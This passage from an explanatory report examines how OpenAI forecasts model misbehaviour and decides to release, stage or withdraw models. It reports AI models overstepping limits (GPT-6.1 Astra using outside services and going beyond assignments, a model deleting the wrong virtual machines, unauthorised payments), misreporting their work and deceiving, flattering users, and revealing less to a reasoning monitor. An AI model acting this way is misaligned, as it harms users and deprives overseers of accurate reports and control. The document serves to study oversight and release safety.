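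Such close agreement is surprising because Petri tests for severe failures, while WildChat consists mostly of ordinary chats. Both rankings may largely reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or following instructions badly, and if so, their agreement is little evidence about rare dangers. The judge was also an OpenAI model, and it graded OpenAI's models alongside other companies'. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is also made by OpenAI, so this check doesn't rule out a bias towards OpenAI's models.

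### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI first published forecasts of this kind in March 2026, in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It estimated that 99.9534% of answers would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 answers. The actual rate was 63.4. The revised forecast in April was 36.5, so the improved simulation was less accurate in this category.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method "still experimental" and says that some estimates had significant biases. It forecast about 56 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 answers. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI had changed its simulation too much between the cards. A direct comparison of simulations of the two models showed no significant change in harassment.

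For the same reason, OpenAI couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use. It promised to prioritise such checks in future. Until it does them regularly, readers of a system card get the first four steps of the method without the fifth, which they need to judge how far to trust the forecasts.

The GPT-5.6 card includes a useful check made before release. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 answer its own users' messages again, and the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. This is encouraging, but it needs to be confirmed in real use because the forecast for GPT-5.4 failed.

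The card also reports four significant changes from GPT-5.5, including a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a drop of about 30% in false claims of finished work. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it didn't adjust for the number of categories. With 20 categories, that standard could produce about two false alarms, so some of the four changes may not be real.

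A forecast of how a model would behave with OpenAI's own programmers was more accurate. Simulations suggested that seriously unwanted actions in Codex would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of its use inside the company showed an increase of similar size. In one case the model couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking.

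OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found about 53% fewer warnings of serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.6 Sol. The warnings came from a monitor that read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore be due to the monitor missing more. But Astra also did better in tests that recorded its actions in workplace software, where 3.0% of its tasks ended in an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

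## How OpenAI decides to release, hold back or withdraw a model

Even with an accurate forecast of how often a model will misbehave, people at OpenAI still have to decide how much misbehaviour to accept, whether to release the model, who gets it first and when to withdraw it.

### Learning from public use

When OpenAI opened ChatGPT in November 2022, it called the service a free "research preview" and asked users for feedback. It reasoned that a developer can't foresee everything people will do with a model, so it should release models gradually and apply what it learns from their use to the next one. OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment, and its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) still names it as a basis of its safety framework.

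OpenAI's release policy becomes riskier as more people use ChatGPT. By April 2025 many people were asking it for deeply personal advice, and the company later admitted that this use hadn't been a primary focus.

OpenAI's formal rules for releases dealt with other dangers. At a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, OpenAI listed ten safety practices, the first of which was testing models before release. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

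The Decoder reported that OpenAI could adjust these requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk didn't rise. It also mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. But the flattering GPT-4o update might have passed even a long review under this framework, because flattery isn't one of the dangerous capabilities the framework covers.

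### The promises of May 2025

After withdrawing that update, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds to block a launch, even if it could measure them only roughly and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early in an "alpha" phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

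A withdrawal five weeks later was an early sign of how closely OpenAI was monitoring its models. On 6 June 2025 OpenAI announced that it was rolling back a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, that it had deployed less than a week before. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring had detected an increase in "content flags".

The one-sentence announcement doesn't specify what kind of content the monitoring had flagged or how large the increase was. If the update made answers longer, some of the increase could have come from length alone. For example, if a filter flags one passage in 1,000, an answer of three passages has about a 0.3% chance of being flagged and an answer of six about 0.6%, even if the content is no worse than before. OpenAI was still right to roll back first and investigate afterwards, because it had a working older version and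 gave up little by returning to it.

The models' log doesn't list the release of that o4-mini version, so its readers learned about the update only when OpenAI withdrew it. This was a poor start for the promise to announce small changes. OpenAI later did better. It even announced in March 2026 that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". But OpenAI took 25 days to disclose its January 2026 cuts to thinking time.

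OpenAI's record of disclosing known limitations got worse. When it updated voice conversations in June 2025, it warned of odd changes in pitch and rare sounds resembling adverts. In the entries for updates to the Instant models between February and May 2026, it described improvements in tone and style but no known weaknesses in the answers. The log also contains no mention of an opt-in alpha trial in the year after the promise, though OpenAI had committed to such trials only "in some cases" and could have run one privately.

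OpenAI's promise about hands-on testing is the hardest to check. Employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins before its release, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it instead of holding the model back. That was a reasonable response to a harmless habit, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if testers had a vague worry about something more serious.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

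On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Researchers had raised safety concerns about the model, which OpenAI had intended for ChatGPT and Codex, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about its work, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The tests also found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes by not accurately disclosing what it had done. It used outside services and went beyond its assignments without asking permission, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI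 cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

The improvement and the faults may be related. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent. Persistence helps an agent finish a difficult job, but does harm when the agent should stop and ask. Such a model would score highly on a benchmark that counts only finished jobs.

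News reports disagreed about how final the decision was. Beaumont called it a delay, while Gangwar called it a cancellation but noted that OpenAI could still release the model later. Customers got GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks afterwards.

This is the best public evidence that OpenAI will block a launch because of a model's behavior. OpenAI made the decision the day before its developer conference, where a new flagship would have been welcome. Sam Altman was also calling for slower development at the time, so releasing a model with these faults would have been embarrassing.

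But the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was probably easier than the one in April 2025, because the test results and the researchers' concerns seem to have agreed. In April 2025, the scores were good and only some testers felt uneasy. OpenAI has not yet shown publicly that it will block a launch on testers' impressions alone, though it may already have done so for a minor update without outsiders hearing about it.

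### The reviews of November 2026

OpenAI described its current process in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. A model moves from research to staff use and then to public release, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Employees use the model for real work, which helps OpenAI decide whether to release it. OpenAI then runs further tests, reviews the warnings its monitoring raised during staff use and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

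Staff are well placed to notice an agent that exceeds its permissions, because they give it code and company documents to work on. They are less likely to talk to an office tool about loneliness. Staff use is therefore a better test for the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra than for GPT-4o's flattery.

OpenAI also wants written safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed the shelving, applies the idea to large training runs and calls it an "aspirational north star". A safety case could have helped in April 2025 if its author had needed to show evidence that the update wouldn't flatter people, because no such evidence existed. If the author hadn't thought of flattery, the safety case would have missed it, as the tests did.

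Outsiders now have a larger part in these reviews. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models, are to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But OpenAI's leadership still makes the decision under the Preparedness Framework.

Regulation adds some duties after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles severe risks under Californian and European law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* states that OpenAI must review its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and revise them if post-training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. The six-month review won't do much for ChatGPT users, since recent models have lasted just over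 five months in the app on average. The duty to revise reports after a change is more useful, but a change in a model's manner alone might not trigger it.

### How a staged release limits harm

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a few people before everyone else. For ChatGPT, the process looks roughly like this:

1. Employees use the new version.
2. A small share of users get it in an A/B test.
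3. OpenAI extends it to everyone over hours or days, sometimes starting with particular plans or products.
4. Staff watch ratings, patterns of use, complaints and automated flags.
5. If the signals are bad enough, OpenAI moves people back to the previous version.

In its accounts of the GPT-4o and o4-mini withdrawals, OpenAI doesn't say how bad the signals have to be before it acts. Setting a numerical threshold in advance would make a bad result harder to explain away.

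OpenAI sometimes gives selected organisations a model first. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. GPT-6 Astra also went first to a limited set of organisations. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it was the first model the company rated "Critical", the level above "High", for hacking ability. Choosing customers this way keeps a powerful model from likely attackers, but OpenAI won't learn much from those customers' work about how the model treats a teenager or a patient.

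Releasing a new version to a small share of users first limits how many conversations it can mishandle. Suppose, for illustration, that people have 500 million conversations with ChatGPT a day and that a new version mishandles one in 10,000. It would mishandle 500 a day if OpenAI gave it 1% of the conversations, and 50,000 a day after a full release. A week at 1% would therefore produce 3,500 mishandled conversations, while a full release that OpenAI withdrew after five days would produce 250,000.

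Whether anyone notices those 500 conversations depends on which signal they monitor. If an automated monitor normally flags 10,000 of the 5 million conversations and also catches every new failure, the count rises to 10,500. Chance usually moves the count by only about 100, so the increase is obvious within a day.

Suppose users rate 1% of conversations and a tenth of the ratings are negative. Only about five of the 500 bad conversations would be rated, and even if all five ratings were negative, they would be hard to notice among the usual 5,000 thumbs-down. If the fault is flattery, the ratings may even improve.

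Harm that develops slowly is harder to detect. To learn whether a version worsens people's delusions over three months, OpenAI would have to keep the same people on it for three months. In a 1% release, the fault in the example would affect 45,000 conversations in that time, fewer than it would affect in one day of full release. But OpenAI changes the free product's default model about once a month, and couldn't do so if each change had to wait three months for the previous one's results.

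### Faults that last longer

Anthropic has had similar difficulties. The table shows how long some faults at the two companies lasted before a fix.

| Fault | Company | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction that limited answer length, April 2026 | Anthropic | 4 |
| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | about 5 |
| o4-mini version with more flagged content, June 2025 | OpenAI | under 7 |
| Bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning, March 2026 | Anthropic | 15 |
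| Accidental cut to Extended thinking, January 2026 | OpenAI | 25 |
| Lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code, March 2026 | Anthropic | 34 |

The three longest-lasting faults reduced how much a model reasoned or how much of its reasoning it kept. The slightly worse answers still looked normal, and users had no better ones to compare them with. The list includes only faults that the companies disclosed, so it probably leaves out the subtlest ones.

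Anthropic's remedies include a waiting period for risky changes to Claude Code. OpenAI's promises of May 2025 cover more products and give testers' judgement more weight, but they don't include a minimum wait. Anthropic's approach is better suited to faults that appear slowly, provided someone measures the right thing during the wait.

Published safety frameworks concern catastrophic risks, so they don't help much with this comparison. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that companies' policies share, such as conditions for halting development and a schedule for tests before and after release. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria.

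Withdrawing a version also has limits. The earlier version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 flattered people too. A rollback can't undo advice someone has already followed, and ChatGPT may keep memories it saved while the faulty version was running.

### Whether users have agreed to be tested

OpenAI's main argument for learning from public use is that some faults appear only there. After the GPT-4o failure, it wrote that real use helps it find subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that its tests miss. A/B tests are also defensible, because giving each update to everybody at once would expose far more people to any faults and leave OpenAI with no comparison group.

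The objection to A/B tests is that the people in them haven't knowingly agreed to take part. Someone who asks ChatGPT about stopping a medication may not know that the answer comes from a trial version, or that a thumbs-up could help get that version released. The risk is greater than in the page-layout tests that companies routinely run without asking users, because a chat model might praise someone for stopping their medication.

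The need to test models in real use justifies exposing users to some risk, but it doesn't justify leaving them uninformed. It is also a weak excuse for faults that a developer could have found earlier. A test for sycophancy existed years before the April 2025 update, and OpenAI can now replay old conversations with an unreleased model.

A trial that relied only on volunteers could also miss a fault that mainly harms people who are ill or isolated, because people who sign up for early versions are probably more confident with the technology than average. Leaving vulnerable people out protects them during the trial, but OpenAI doesn't learn how the new version affects them until everyone has it.

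OpenAI could start with volunteers and then run a randomized test in which ChatGPT labels the new version and lets people switch back. People might rate a version differently if they know it is new. Automated monitoring would still work, though OpenAI would have to account for the people who switched back.
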